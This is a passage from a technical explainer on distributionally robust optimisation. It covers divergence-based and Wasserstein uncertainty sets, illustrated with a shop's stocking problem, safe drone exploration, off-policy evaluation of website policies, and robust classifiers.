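Write ℓᵢ for the loss in scenario i, which is minus the profit. The adversary maximises Σ pᵢℓᵢ subject to two limits. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier η to the rule that probabilities add up to one. Whatever the values of λ and η, the worst-case expected loss is at most

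η + ρλ + Σ max over pᵢ ≥ 0 of [pᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) − λqᵢφ(pᵢ/qᵢ)].

The scenarios no longer affect one another, so each maximum is a problem in one variable. Substituting pᵢ = qᵢt turns it into λqᵢφ\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), where φ\*(s) is the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. Mathematicians call φ\* the *conjugate* of φ, and textbooks list it for most common choices. The bound becomes

η + ρλ + λ Σ qᵢ φ\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

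Every choice of λ and η gives a valid bound. The lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss because q is at distance zero from itself and so lies strictly inside the set. The order therefore earns at least z under every p in the set if and only if some pair of λ and η makes the bound at most −z. This condition is called the *robust counterpart*. A solver can search for Q, λ and η together, and any local optimum is global because the bound is convex in all three.

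With the modified chi-squared distance, φ\*(s) = s + s²/4 as long as s is at least −2. The bound is then

mean loss + ρλ + (average of (ℓᵢ − η)²)/(4λ).

The best η is the mean loss, which turns the last term into the variance divided by 4λ. The best λ is then √(variance/4ρ), and the result is

worst-case expected profit = mean profit − √(ρ × variance of profit).

For an order of 8, the variance is 48, so the worst case is 8 − 2.40 = 5.60. For an order of 10, the variance is 96 and the worst case is 4.61. An order of 8 has the highest worst case of all possible orders. Against this order, the adversary moves probability from medium demand to low demand, which makes the probabilities of low, medium and high demand 0.525, 0.225 and 0.25.

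The formula holds until the adversary has reduced some scenario's probability to zero. Beyond that point, it overstates how bad the worst case is. Other smooth divergences give almost the same answer when ρ is small. When the shop orders 8 units, for example, the Kullback-Leibler set at the same confidence level gives 5.62 instead of 5.60. According to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the worst-case cost under any of these divergences initially grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the cost. Duchi cites a theorem showing that the formula's error is of order 1/N.

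The choice of φ does affect what kind of problem the computer has to solve:

| Divergence | φ(t) | Robust counterpart of a linear constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Variation distance | \|t − 1\| | Linear programme |
| Modified chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Conic quadratic |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)²/t | Conic quadratic |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | Conic quadratic |
| Kullback-Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | General convex |
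| Burg entropy | −log t + t − 1 | General convex |
| J-divergence | (t − 1) log t | General convex |

A conic quadratic problem is a linear programme that may also limit the lengths of vectors, and standard software can solve large ones. For the three general convex cases, Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that interior-point algorithms, which approach the optimum through the inside of the permitted region, run in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The conjugate of the J-divergence has no closed formula, but the J-divergence is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler and Burg functions, so Ben-Tal and colleagues split it into those two. The variation distance has a kink at t = 1, so the formula for ρ does not apply to it.

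The same derivation works whenever the loss in each scenario is a convex function of the decision. Ben-Tal and colleagues apply it to an investor choosing a portfolio. The best robust portfolio satisfies the standard asset-pricing equation, with the adversary's probabilities in place of the estimated ones.

### Twelve items and 10,000 possible truths

For the numerical test, Ben-Tal and colleagues gave each of the twelve items its own prices and estimated probabilities but the same three levels of demand. They calculated robust orders for sample sizes from 10 to 1,000, using 95% sets based on the Burg entropy and on a version of the Hellinger distance. They also calculated ordinary orders, which treat the estimates as exact. They then drew 10,000 sets of possible true probabilities and calculated what each order would earn on average under each one. The shop had a budget of 1,000, but ten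 units of every item cost 600, so the budget had no effect on the orders.

When the aim was to maximise total profit, the robust orders earned less on average than the ordinary ones with small samples, and practically the same with larger samples. When the aim was to maximise the profit of the least profitable item, the robust orders had a higher average and a much narrower range, and they avoided substantial losses. This is probably because a good result for one item can offset a bad one for another in a total, whereas the minimum falls whenever any one item does badly. Less variation in each item's profit therefore raises the average minimum.

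The two divergences performed alike. This agrees with the mean-minus-√(ρ·variance) formula, under which smooth divergences differ little once ρ is small. The small-sample correction to ρ mattered only when N was small.

Ben-Tal and colleagues tested the orders against 10,000 sets of true demand probabilities. They drew each probability from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a spread chosen so that about 95 per cent of the draws fell inside the modified chi-squared set for that sample size. The draws were therefore closer to the estimate when N was larger. The experiment measures how well the orders perform under sampling error of about the expected size, but it doesn't test what happens when demand changes after the shop has collected its data.

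### More data, less protection against change

Because ρ is proportional to 1/N, the set shrinks as records accumulate. For the first item, with the estimates held fixed, the modified chi-squared set gives:

| Observations | ρ | Worst case, order of 8 | Worst case, order of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.64 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 5.60 | 4.61 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 7.24 | 6.93 |
| 5,000 | 0.0012 | 7.76 | 7.66 |

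The set should behave this way when the uncertainty comes from sampling error. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan prove that if ρ shrinks as 1/N, the robust solution converges to the best solution for the distribution that produces the data. They also give a condition under which one more observation is certain to improve the worst case. For the order of 8 at N = 50, another day of medium or high demand meets this condition, but not another day of low demand, to which the worst-case distribution already assigns extra probability.

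Now suppose a rival opens across the road and the true probabilities become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The modified chi-squared distance between the estimated source probabilities and these new target ones is 0.45, well outside the radius of 0.12, so the guarantee that an order of 8 would earn at least 5.60 on average no longer holds. That order now earns 4.0 on average. It was still a good choice, since no other quantity earns more and 10 units would earn only 1.6.

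With 13 or fewer observations, ρ would have been large enough for the set to contain the new probabilities. The shop's 50 observations give it a better estimate of the old demand, but a smaller set that excludes the new probabilities. With unlimited data, the set contains only the source distribution, and robust optimisation becomes the same as ordinary optimisation.

Ben-Tal's later keynote, *Robust Optimization of Uncertain Optimization Problems Affected by Ambiguous Probability Distributions* (2019), separates estimation errors from prediction errors, which arise because some data, such as future demand and prices, do not yet exist when the problem is solved. The statistical radius covers only estimation errors. When the data are too poor to fix q, the original paper offers a second layer of protection by letting q itself range over a set, and the counterpart remains solvable. A shop that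 expected a change could use this second layer, but it would have to choose the size of the second set without a formula based on N.

### Demand that nobody has recorded

A change in demand may also bring a scenario that is missing from the records and so has an estimated probability of zero. The growth rate of φ(t) determines whether the adversary can use such a scenario. If φ(t)/t grows without limit, as with the Kullback-Leibler, modified chi-squared and J-divergences, giving an unseen scenario any probability makes the divergence infinite. The uncertainty set then excludes unseen scenarios at any radius, a weakness it shares with importance weighting.

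If φ(t)/t stays below some limit, the penalty is finite and the adversary can assign the scenario some probability. Love and Bayraksan call this "popping" the scenario. The Burg entropy, chi-squared, Hellinger and variation distances all permit it, but only the most costly scenario on the list can pop. In a small electricity-planning problem with five observations, Love and Bayraksan left the costliest of six scenarios unobserved. The Burg set at the 95% level gave it a worst-case probability of 63%.

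They also ask whether the adversary can suppress an observed scenario, meaning reduce its probability to zero. The Kullback-Leibler, modified chi-squared, Hellinger and variation distances allow this, while the other three do not. Ben-Tal and colleagues advise against suppression when the scenarios come from good data. They recommend a divergence that can pop scenarios when the list combines observations with cases that experts consider worth guarding against. If the list comes only from observation and nobody understands the process well, they recommend a divergence that cannot pop scenarios. Ruling out popping in that case is sensible for sampling error, but it leaves the decision unprotected against a new kind of event.

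Popping also makes the result depend heavily on which scenarios the analyst lists. Suppose the shop adds a demand of 100 units, which it has never seen. With four scenarios and N = 50, the Burg radius is 0.078, and the adversary can move up to 7.5 per cent of the probability to the new scenario. At a demand of 100, an order of 8 would lose 352, mostly from unmet demand. Adding this scenario lowers the worst-case expected profit from about 5.6 to below −19. If the shop had added a demand of 12 instead, the adversary could have moved the same 7.5 per cent to it.

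### Counting how far demand moves

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, attribute this behaviour to the way a φ-divergence compares the probabilities of each scenario separately, regardless of how similar two scenarios are. Their example summarises each photograph by how many pixels it has at each of 256 grey levels. A poor camera records a low-contrast version of a scene. The true picture has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, while a picture too dark to show much detail has a divergence of only 2.33. Any Kullback-Leibler set around the recorded picture that is large enough to contain the true one therefore also contains the dark one.

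The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The true picture is 30.7 from the recorded one and the dark picture is 84.0 from it, so a set can include the first and exclude the second. Distributions in a Wasserstein set can also give probability to outcomes that nobody has observed, but moving probability further uses up more of the set's radius. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from a demand of 10 to a demand of 12 uses up 0.02 of the radius, and moving it to 100 uses up 0.9.

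There is also a statistical argument for Wasserstein sets. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler set around the observed sample contains it with probability zero, while a suitably calibrated Wasserstein set can contain it with high probability. This problem doesn't arise for the shop in the 2013 paper because it has only three levels of demand, fixed in advance.

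Gao and Kleywegt compared the Burg and Wasserstein sets on a newsvendor problem with demand between 0 and 100, equal costs for ordering too much and too little, and samples of 50 and 500 observations. They chose each set's radius so that the set would contain the true distribution with a probability above 95 per cent. When demand was concentrated around 50, the worst case in the Burg set had a large spike at exactly 100, the edge of the permitted range, and the spike was especially large with 50 observations. The worst case in the Wasserstein set had two smooth humps, one for low demand and one for high. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the Wasserstein set is more realistic, though they compared the shapes of the worst cases, not the profits from the resulting orders.

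A more realistic adversary does not always change the decision. For the first item in the shop, changing demand by one unit changes the profit by 4, whether the shop has stock left over or runs out. If demand has no upper limit, an adversary with a Wasserstein radius of θ can move some of the high demand higher and lower the mean profit of any order by the maximum of 4θ. At θ = 0.5, orders of 8 and 10 both have a worst-case mean profit of 6, so they tie as they did at the start. The chi-squared set favours 8 because it penalises variance, while this Wasserstein set penalises the steepest slope of the profit, which is the same for both orders.

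Wasserstein sets also need far more data when many quantities are uncertain at once. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) states that the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for d uncertain quantities, and that no better general rate exists. If a shop treats the demands for its twelve items jointly, it needs about 4,000 times as much data to halve the radius. The paper makes the set smaller by building in known causal relations between the quantities.

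### How later work chooses the radius

At a radius of zero, a robust method treats the probabilities estimated from the data as exact. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein set with a very large radius leads to classical robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome and ignores probabilities. For the first item, with demand anywhere from 4 to 10, classical robust optimisation gives an order of 7 and a guaranteed profit of at least 2. The confidence-region formula is only one way to choose a radius between these extremes.

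That formula is stricter than necessary if the shop cares only about expected profit. Duchi describes a 1990 result by Art Owen, which shows that the chi-squared quantile needs only one degree of freedom to cover the mean of a single quantity, such as the profit from an order chosen in advance, however many scenarios there are. The quantile falls from 5.99 to 3.84, and the worst case for the order of 8 at N = 50 rises from 5.60 to 6.08. With 101 levels of demand, the quantile would fall much further. The smaller radius, however, no longer ensures that the set contains the true probabilities 95 per cent of the time.

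*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists two other common approaches, tuning the radius on validation data and treating it as a design choice that trades robustness against caution. It adds a third, which takes the scale of the radius from conformal prediction, a technique that sets error margins from past errors. According to the paper, this radius is a useful starting point but does not generally guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

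Other recent methods let the radius vary. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a model learns to predict a high quantile of its own forecast error under current conditions and uses that as the radius. Further training adjusts the radius to improve decisions, with penalties to keep it from growing needlessly or collapsing. A shop could use a small radius in an ordinary week and a large one before a holiday, if its records include enough holidays.

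The radius can also depend on the decision. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) suggests a larger radius for decisions whose estimated results look too good to be true. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) considers a seller whose prices affect demand, so each new price creates its own shift. Its radius adds a term for sampling error to a term that grows with the distance between the possible prices and those the seller has already tried. Recording more sales at the old prices does not reduce the second term. A radius rarely includes a term for a change in the world. This one can because the seller causes the change and the method limits how much demand can shift for a given change in price.

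Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that a set often needs a large radius because it is badly shaped. If a forecasting model is consistently wrong in one direction, a set centred on its forecasts must be large to include the true distribution, so it also includes many implausible distributions on the other side. Refitting the same kind of model on more data may not remove the error. Their method uses held-out data to find where the model puts too much or too little probability, then shifts and reshapes the whole set to correct for this. In synthetic tests and an application to power outages, it led to better decisions than standard Wasserstein sets, including sets centred on retrained models. The theory assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from the distribution the decision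 will face, so the correction works only for errors that have already appeared in the data.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) also addresses excessive caution, by having the adversary maximise *regret* instead of minimising profit. Regret is the gap between what an order earns and what the best order for the same distribution would have earned. In the paper's example, a newsvendor buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. The seller loses little on an unsold paper and much more on a missed sale, so ordering too few for fear of low demand can be expensive.

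A shop with no data about a coming change can still set the radius by choosing a change it wants to be protected against. To include the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the modified chi-squared set for the first item needs a radius of 0.45, almost four times the statistical value at N = 50. The robust order is still 8, but the guaranteed profit falls from 5.60 to 3.34.

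## Shifts the system can compute in advance: landing a drone and testing a policy

When the target distribution follows from a system's own plan, the analyst can compute, or at least estimate, the inverse weight r(x) that the regression of Chen and colleagues needs. A drone's planned path largely determines which heights and speeds it will meet, and a website's new rule for choosing articles determines how often the site will show each one. A shopkeeper, by contrast, cannot calculate how a new rival will change demand, so the radius of the uncertainty set remains partly a guess.

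### A drone that learns by landing

*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) applies the regression to safe exploration, which means collecting the data a controller needs without wrecking the machine. The main example is a drone that has to learn to land fast. Close to the ground, the air under the rotors changes the forces on the drone in ways that standard models capture poorly. Fast landings would provide the data to learn these forces, but a drone without that data may crash on its first attempt.

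For vertical motion, the physics is

mass × acceleration = thrust − weight + d(x),

where x is the drone's height and speed, and d(x) is the force that the standard model leaves out. The regression predicts d(x), and the controller adjusts the thrust to cancel the predicted force. It also pushes the drone back towards the planned path whenever the drone strays. If the prediction were perfect, the drone would settle onto the path exactly, so any lasting deviation comes from the prediction error.

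Liu and colleagues assume that a given height and speed always produce the same force, which makes each new path a case of covariate shift. The states recorded on earlier flights form the source distribution, and the states along the proposed path form the target distribution. They estimate both densities by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each point and adds up the bumps. The regression uses features from the last hidden layer of a neural network, which are learned from the data.

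The exploration loop works as follows:

1. Before the first flight, there are no data and the model is just the base distribution.
2. For each path in a fixed pool of candidates, the algorithm predicts the unmodelled force at every point and finds the largest predicted standard deviation, σ_m.
3. It multiplies σ_m by a constant β to get an error limit, ε_m, and converts this limit into a tube around the path that should contain the actual flight.
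4. It rejects the path if any flight inside the tube would be unsafe.
5. The drone flies the best remaining path, such as the fastest landing.
6. The algorithm adds the new measurements to the training data, refits the model and returns to step 2.

The algorithm therefore tends to choose paths it can only just certify. Data from each flight raise r(x) on slightly more ambitious paths, which narrows their tubes and lets the algorithm certify them next.

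### The error bound and its stand-in

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the regression's error along a new path. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected squared error on the target ≤ C·[1/(2RB + 1/σ₀²) + η + complexity term + 3D²√(log(2/δ)/2n)].

C is an upper limit on the importance weight, R is the smallest estimated r(x) at any training point, and B is a lower limit on the multiplier M_yy. The first term in the brackets is therefore the regression's variance formula at its least certain training point. η is the tolerance on the feature averages, and the complexity term is larger for more flexible models. In the last term, n is the number of training points and D is the largest gap between the predictions of any two models in the family. Guo and colleagues later built on this bound for the theorem on squared error described earlier.

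The bound is often too loose to use. If D is 1, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the last term is 0.13. With C = 10, it adds 1.3 to the bound, but the squared error cannot exceed 1 if the outcomes stay within the same range as the predictions. The theorem also assumes that the training points are independent draws, but successive states of one flight are closely related. Finally, the theorem bounds the average error, but a crash may depend on the largest error.

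Liu and colleagues give a separate bound on the largest error within a fixed distance of the training data. It grows with the product of that distance and the sum of the steepest slopes of the true force and the model. An engineer can limit the model's slope when training the network, but has to assume a value for the true force's slope, because the true force is unknown. The proofs of both bounds replace the squared error (y − ŷ)² with |y² − ŷ²|, which is valid only when the true value y and the prediction ŷ have the same sign. If they are 1 and −1, the squared error is 4 but its replacement is 0.

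A second theorem converts the prediction error into a flight error. If the error in the predicted force never exceeds ε_m, the distance between the planned and actual states shrinks exponentially until it is at most γ·ε_m. In one dimension,

γ = √(1/Λ² + 4)/K,

where K and Λ are gains that determine how strongly the controller corrects deviations. Stronger correction means a narrower tube.

Liu and colleagues' other test case is a pendulum that must follow a swing of size 1 in an unknown wind while keeping its angle below 1.5. The base distribution has a variance of 0.5, and β is 0.5. Suppose both gains are 1, so γ is 2.24. Before there are any data, σ_m is 0.71, ε_m is 0.35 and the tube has a radius of 0.79, so the algorithm can certify swings of up to 0.71. To certify the full swing, it needs a predicted variance below 0.2 along the whole path.

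In this calculation, as in the experiments, ε_m is β times the model's own standard deviation σ, because Liu and colleagues found the proven bound hard to evaluate. They justify the substitution by assuming that the true force is a random draw from the distribution that the model predicts. They used β = 1 for the drone and 0.5 for the pendulum. These values are low even on that assumption, since a normally distributed error stays within one standard deviation 68 per cent of the time and within half a standard deviation 38 per cent of the time. The algorithm also checks σ only along the planned path, although the drone may fly anywhere in the tube. The tests therefore show how well a plausible safety check works, but the theorems do not guarantee that the flights were safe.

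### Results in simulation

In the pendulum task, the algorithm could choose any swing from just above 0 up to 1. It began with small swings and moved to larger ones, staying within the safety limit. The tracking error fell from round to round, and the largest importance weight stayed bounded, as the theorem requires.

In the drone task, each planned path descends from a height of 1.5 to the ground, or to a chosen height above it so that the drone can collect data near the ground without touching it. A landing counts as a crash if the downward speed at touchdown reaches 1. Each path slows to a stop at its final height, so only a tracking error can cause a crash.

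The simulated forces come from the neural network in *Neural Lander* (2018), which learned them from real flights. According to that paper, the network estimates forces near the ground much better than the standard theoretical formula.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the same loop with Gaussian processes, the usual tool for safe exploration. A Gaussian process predicts a function from its values at nearby points, with error bars that widen farther from the data. The analyst chooses a kernel, which determines how smooth the function should be. Robust regression landed the drone faster than Gaussian processes did with either of two common kernels. Liu and colleagues say this is because a suitable kernel is hard to choose for forces near the ground, especially when the model predicts forces in three dimensions at once.

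This comparison does not isolate the benefit of accounting for covariate shift. The robust regression used a neural network and the Gaussian processes did not, and the simulated truth was also a neural network. A fairer test would have included the same regression with r(x) fixed at 1.

### A spacecraft that still hits obstacles

In *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020), Nakka, Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed pool of paths with a planner that designs its own. They tested it on a simulated spacecraft robot that moves among obstacles on a flat surface with unknown friction. The robust regression learned the friction, starting from 40 data points collected in a small safe area.

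The planner limits the risk of collision with a given obstacle at any moment to 5 per cent for *every* distribution with the predicted mean and variance. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The planned position must be at least 4.4 standard deviations from the obstacle, compared with 1.6 if the distribution were known to be normal. The method therefore guards against both the adversary that chooses the friction in unfamiliar states and the adversary that chooses the shape of the resulting distribution of positions.

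In each round, Nakka and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of each kind of path and counted the collisions:

| Planned path | Collisions in first round | Collisions after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the unknown friction | 699 | 563 |
| Minimises fuel | 51 | 38 |
| Seeks out uncertain states | 227 | 107 |

The robust plans were far safer than the plan that ignored friction, and they improved with more data. But exploratory paths, which sought out uncertain states, still led to a collision in more than a tenth of runs. The 5 per cent limit applies to each moment, not to the whole run, so these totals alone do not prove that the predictions were wrong. But Nakka and colleagues name errors in the learned model as one cause of the collisions. The other is that a large predicted variance can push the thrusters to their limits, leaving them unable to correct a deviation. The drone study's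 tracking theorem doesn't account for such limits.

Nakka and colleagues therefore added a safety filter, which overrides the controller when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. With the filter, the robot avoided the obstacles in 20 test runs. The shortfall without the filter arose on an easy learning problem, because the friction in this simulation was proportional to speed.

### Estimating how a new policy would perform

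A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, such as which article to show a particular reader. Before a website adopts a new policy, it may want to know how many clicks the policy would get. Its logs record how readers responded to the articles the old policy chose, but not how they would have responded to others. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the new policy's average reward, in this case clicks, from such logs.

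Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat this as covariate shift. The input is the reader x together with the action a, and the outcome is the reward. If the same kinds of readers visit under both policies, the density of readers cancels out of the inverse weight:

r(x, a) = [p(x)·p_old(a|x)] / [p(x)·p_new(a|x)] = p_old(a|x) / p_new(a|x).

The website's operator wrote the new policy and can compute the denominator from it. The operator also has the numerator if the old policy's probabilities were recorded. This avoids the hardest part of estimating a density ratio. The ratio involves only the probabilities of the actions, and one of the paper's test problems has only ten actions, although each situation is described by 3,072 numbers.

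If the readers change too, the ratio has a second factor, p_source(x)/p_target(x), which the website has to estimate from its old and new readers. The 2024 study by Guo and colleagues also covers this case.

There are three main ways to estimate the new policy's value. The *direct method* fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take. *Inverse propensity scoring* is importance weighting, and multiplies each logged reward by p_new/p_old. A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the direct estimate and adds a weighted correction for the model's errors on the logged cases:

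value = direct estimate + average of [p_new(a|x)/p_old(a|x)]·(reward − predicted reward).

Suppose the old policy showed article A to 90 readers and article B to 10, and 18 readers of A and 6 readers of B clicked. The new policy will show A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent. If the observed click rates of 0.2 and 0.6 are correct, the new policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. For article B, r is 1/9, so the robust regression pulls its prediction towards the base distribution. If it predicts 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the direct estimate is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The ten readers of B made 6 clicks in total, one more than the predicted 5. Each of these readers has a weight of 9, so the correction is 9/100 = 0.09. Adding this to the direct estimate gives the true value of 0.56.

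If the old policy's recorded probabilities are wrong, a good reward model limits the resulting error. Suppose the log gives B's probability as 20 per cent instead of 10. Importance weighting then puts the new policy's value at 0.29, while the doubly robust estimate, with the same predicted rewards, is 0.515. If the model had predicted 0.6 for B, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be 0.56 despite the error in the log. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the reward model or the weights are correct.

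The correction is still sensitive to large weights. In this example, one more click among the ten readers of B raises the estimate by 0.09. Liu and colleagues keep the correction but use the robust regression as the reward model, hence the name "triply robust".

### The 2019 tests

To check their estimates against a known answer, Liu and colleagues converted four classification datasets into decision problems. The action is a guess at the class, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. They compared three kinds of old policy: one that chose every action equally often, one trained on a biased sample, and one whose probabilities they had to estimate from the logs. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) over 20 runs for the best method with an ordinary reward model and the best with a robust one.

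| Dataset | Uniform: ordinary | Uniform: robust | Biased: ordinary | Biased: robust | Estimated: ordinary | Estimated: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.0076 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Optdigits | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Letter | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.070 | 0.033 |

The robust group had the lower error in all twelve comparisons, although the differences under the uniform policy are tiny. The table shows the best method in each group, chosen after the results were known. A website could not choose this way unless it already knew the new policy's true value.

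The full results in the paper's appendix are more mixed. As a direct method, the robust reward model was less accurate than the ordinary one in four of the twelve cases. One of these was CIFAR10 with estimated probabilities, where its error was 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model. The triply robust estimator still had half the error of the doubly robust one in that case. Liu and colleagues credit this to a better direct method, but the appendix shows that the robust direct method was worse there.

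The appendix also reports a version of the regression that ignores the shift by fixing r at 1, a baseline that the drone study lacked. As a direct method, the regression with the true or estimated ratio was more accurate than this baseline in five cases, less accurate in six and equal in one. It was never more accurate when Liu and colleagues had to estimate the old policy's probabilities.

### The 2024 tests

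Guo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on nine datasets, including 360 conditions in which only the policy changed. They grouped the estimators by reward model and counted how often each group had the most accurate one. The group with the robust model had the most accurate estimator in 334 conditions using supplied probabilities for the old policy, and in 327 using estimated ones. The group with r fixed at 1 had it in only 10 and 13, respectively, so the ratio itself made a large difference in these tests.

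When the situations changed as well, in 1,260 conditions, one of the two robust groups came first 78 per cent of the time with the true ratio and 68 per cent with an estimated one. With an estimated ratio, the robust group that ignored the change in situations was usually the more accurate of the two. Similarly, under the larger of two kinds of change in the situations, importance weights that ignored the change beat weights that included it in about 70 per cent of comparisons, even with the true ratio.

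Guo and colleagues also measured when the doubly robust correction stops being useful. In one set of tests, the old policy chose one action with a probability of 0.91, 0.95 or 0.99. They compared the robust direct method with a doubly robust version that divides the correction by the sum of the weights to limit the effect of extreme ones. The direct method was better in 6 of 36 conditions at 0.91 and in 18 at 0.99. On a dataset with 26 actions, an old policy that chooses one action 99 per cent of the time chooses each of the others with a probability of 0.0004. If the new policy chooses one of those with a probability of 0.9, that action's weight is 2,250.

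The strong results under large shifts may be partly due to the base distribution, which had a mean of 0.6. In three of the four new policies in the 360 conditions, Guo and colleagues fixed the probability of the correct action at 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, which is also the policy's true value. A prediction that falls back to 0.6 is therefore off by only 0.1 for two of them. The same base distribution would do badly on a website where one reader in a hundred clicks.

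The adversary could instead change the situations, actions and rewards together, within a Kullback-Leibler set like those of Ben-Tal and colleagues. Guo and colleagues argue that this gives overly cautious estimates, because the set includes many shifts that a change of policy cannot cause. Guo and colleagues' estimators were clearly more accurate than an earlier method that used such a set.

### Where the guarantees break

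The drone and the website both need an accurate r(x) and a stable relation between input and outcome. A gust of wind breaks the second condition, because the drone model's only inputs are height and speed, and wind changes the force at a given height and speed. If the drone has often flown at that height and speed in still air, r(x) is high and the model's uncertainty is low, so the algorithm may certify a path that the wind makes unsafe. The pendulum experiment doesn't test this, because its "unknown wind" was a drag force that depended only on the pendulum's motion, and that dependence stayed the same throughout.

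Adding a wind sensor would make wind an input, so a change in wind would become covariate shift. With little source data for strong wind, r(x) would be low, and the wider error bars could lead the algorithm to reject the path. But the drone's plan does not determine the wind, so the engineer would need a forecast to work out the target distribution.

Logs can also contain hidden influences. Suppose a doctor gives a drug mostly to patients who look strong, but the records do not mention how they looked. The drug will then seem to work better than it would under a policy that gives it to everyone with the same recorded symptoms. Even if the probabilities in the log match how often the doctor prescribed the drug, the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes differs between source and target. Neither the weights nor the robust reward model can correct for this.

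Errors in the old policy's probabilities harm the triply robust estimator more than its name suggests. An ordinary doubly robust estimator can fit its reward model without those probabilities, so an error in them affects only the correction. The robust regression uses the same probabilities to compute r(x, a), so an error can distort both the reward model and the correction.

The two applications also use the prediction differently when data are missing. The drone's algorithm rejects a path if the predicted variance is too large. The direct estimate of a policy's value uses only the predicted mean, so it doesn't reflect how uncertain the prediction is. If a new policy always chooses an action that the old one never took, r is zero and the direct estimate is the mean of the base distribution, whatever the action would earn.

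## Classifiers trained against the worst nearby distribution

A drone's engineers can work out from its planned path which conditions it will meet. The developers of most classifiers have no such forecast, so they cannot calculate r(x). They can instead use the shopkeeper's method, treating each of the N training examples as a scenario with probability 1/N. They draw a φ-divergence set around those probabilities and train the classifier to minimise the worst-case loss over the set. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, under certain conditions, this method produces the same classifier as ERM.

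Hu and colleagues keep the radius ρ fixed because they want protection against a real change in the distribution between training and use. Ben-Tal and colleagues let the shop's ρ shrink as records accumulate, because their set covers sampling error.

### Why the worst case keeps the same order

Let e be a classifier's error rate on the source distribution. A misclassified example costs 1 and a correctly classified one costs 0, so the adversary can gain only by moving probability from correct examples to misclassified ones. It has no reason to prefer one mistake to another. Because φ is convex, the cheapest way to move a given amount of probability is to multiply the probability of every mistake by the same factor, a. A loss that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of e(1 − e), so with the modified chi-squared distance the shop's formula gives

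worst-case error = e·a = e + √(ρ·e(1 − e)).

Two of the shop's orders had the same expected profit but different variances, and the worst case separated them. With error rates, the mean fixes the variance, so the worst case adds no information. For ρ = 0.1:

| Error on the source | Factor on mistakes, a | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.38 | 11.9% |
| 8% | 2.07 | 16.6% |
| 20% | 1.63 | 32.6% |

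Suppose rainy nights make up a tenth of the source pictures. Detector A misclassifies half of the rainy-night pictures and none of the others, so its overall error rate is 5 per cent. Detector B misclassifies 8 per cent of pictures in all conditions. Someone worried that rainy nights will become much more common would choose B, but the worst-case criterion ranks A higher, as ERM does.

A larger radius does not help. The set would need ρ = 9 to include a target consisting only of rainy nights, and A would still have the lower worst-case error, at 70 per cent against 89. At that radius the adversary can also put all the probability on a detector's mistakes if the detector's error rate is at least 1/(1 + ρ), or 10 per cent. All such detectors have a worst-case error of 100 per cent, so the criterion ranks them equally.

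Hu and colleagues prove the general result for every φ-divergence. If one classifier's worst-case error is below 100 per cent, a second classifier has a higher worst-case error than the first exactly when it has a higher ordinary error. Developers who choose a setting, such as the strength of a penalty, by its worst-case error therefore get the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

### From error rates to training losses

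Developers rarely minimise the error rate directly, because it changes only in jumps, when a prediction crosses a threshold, and so has no useful gradient for an algorithm to follow. They instead minimise a smooth substitute such as log loss. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case.

The first of these assumes that the true source distribution is known, that the model can represent any function, and that φ is differentiable, which rules out the variation distance. It covers most of the usual classification losses. Under these conditions, the robust classifier predicts the most probable class in the source at every input to which the adversary gives nonzero probability. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, this includes every input in the source.

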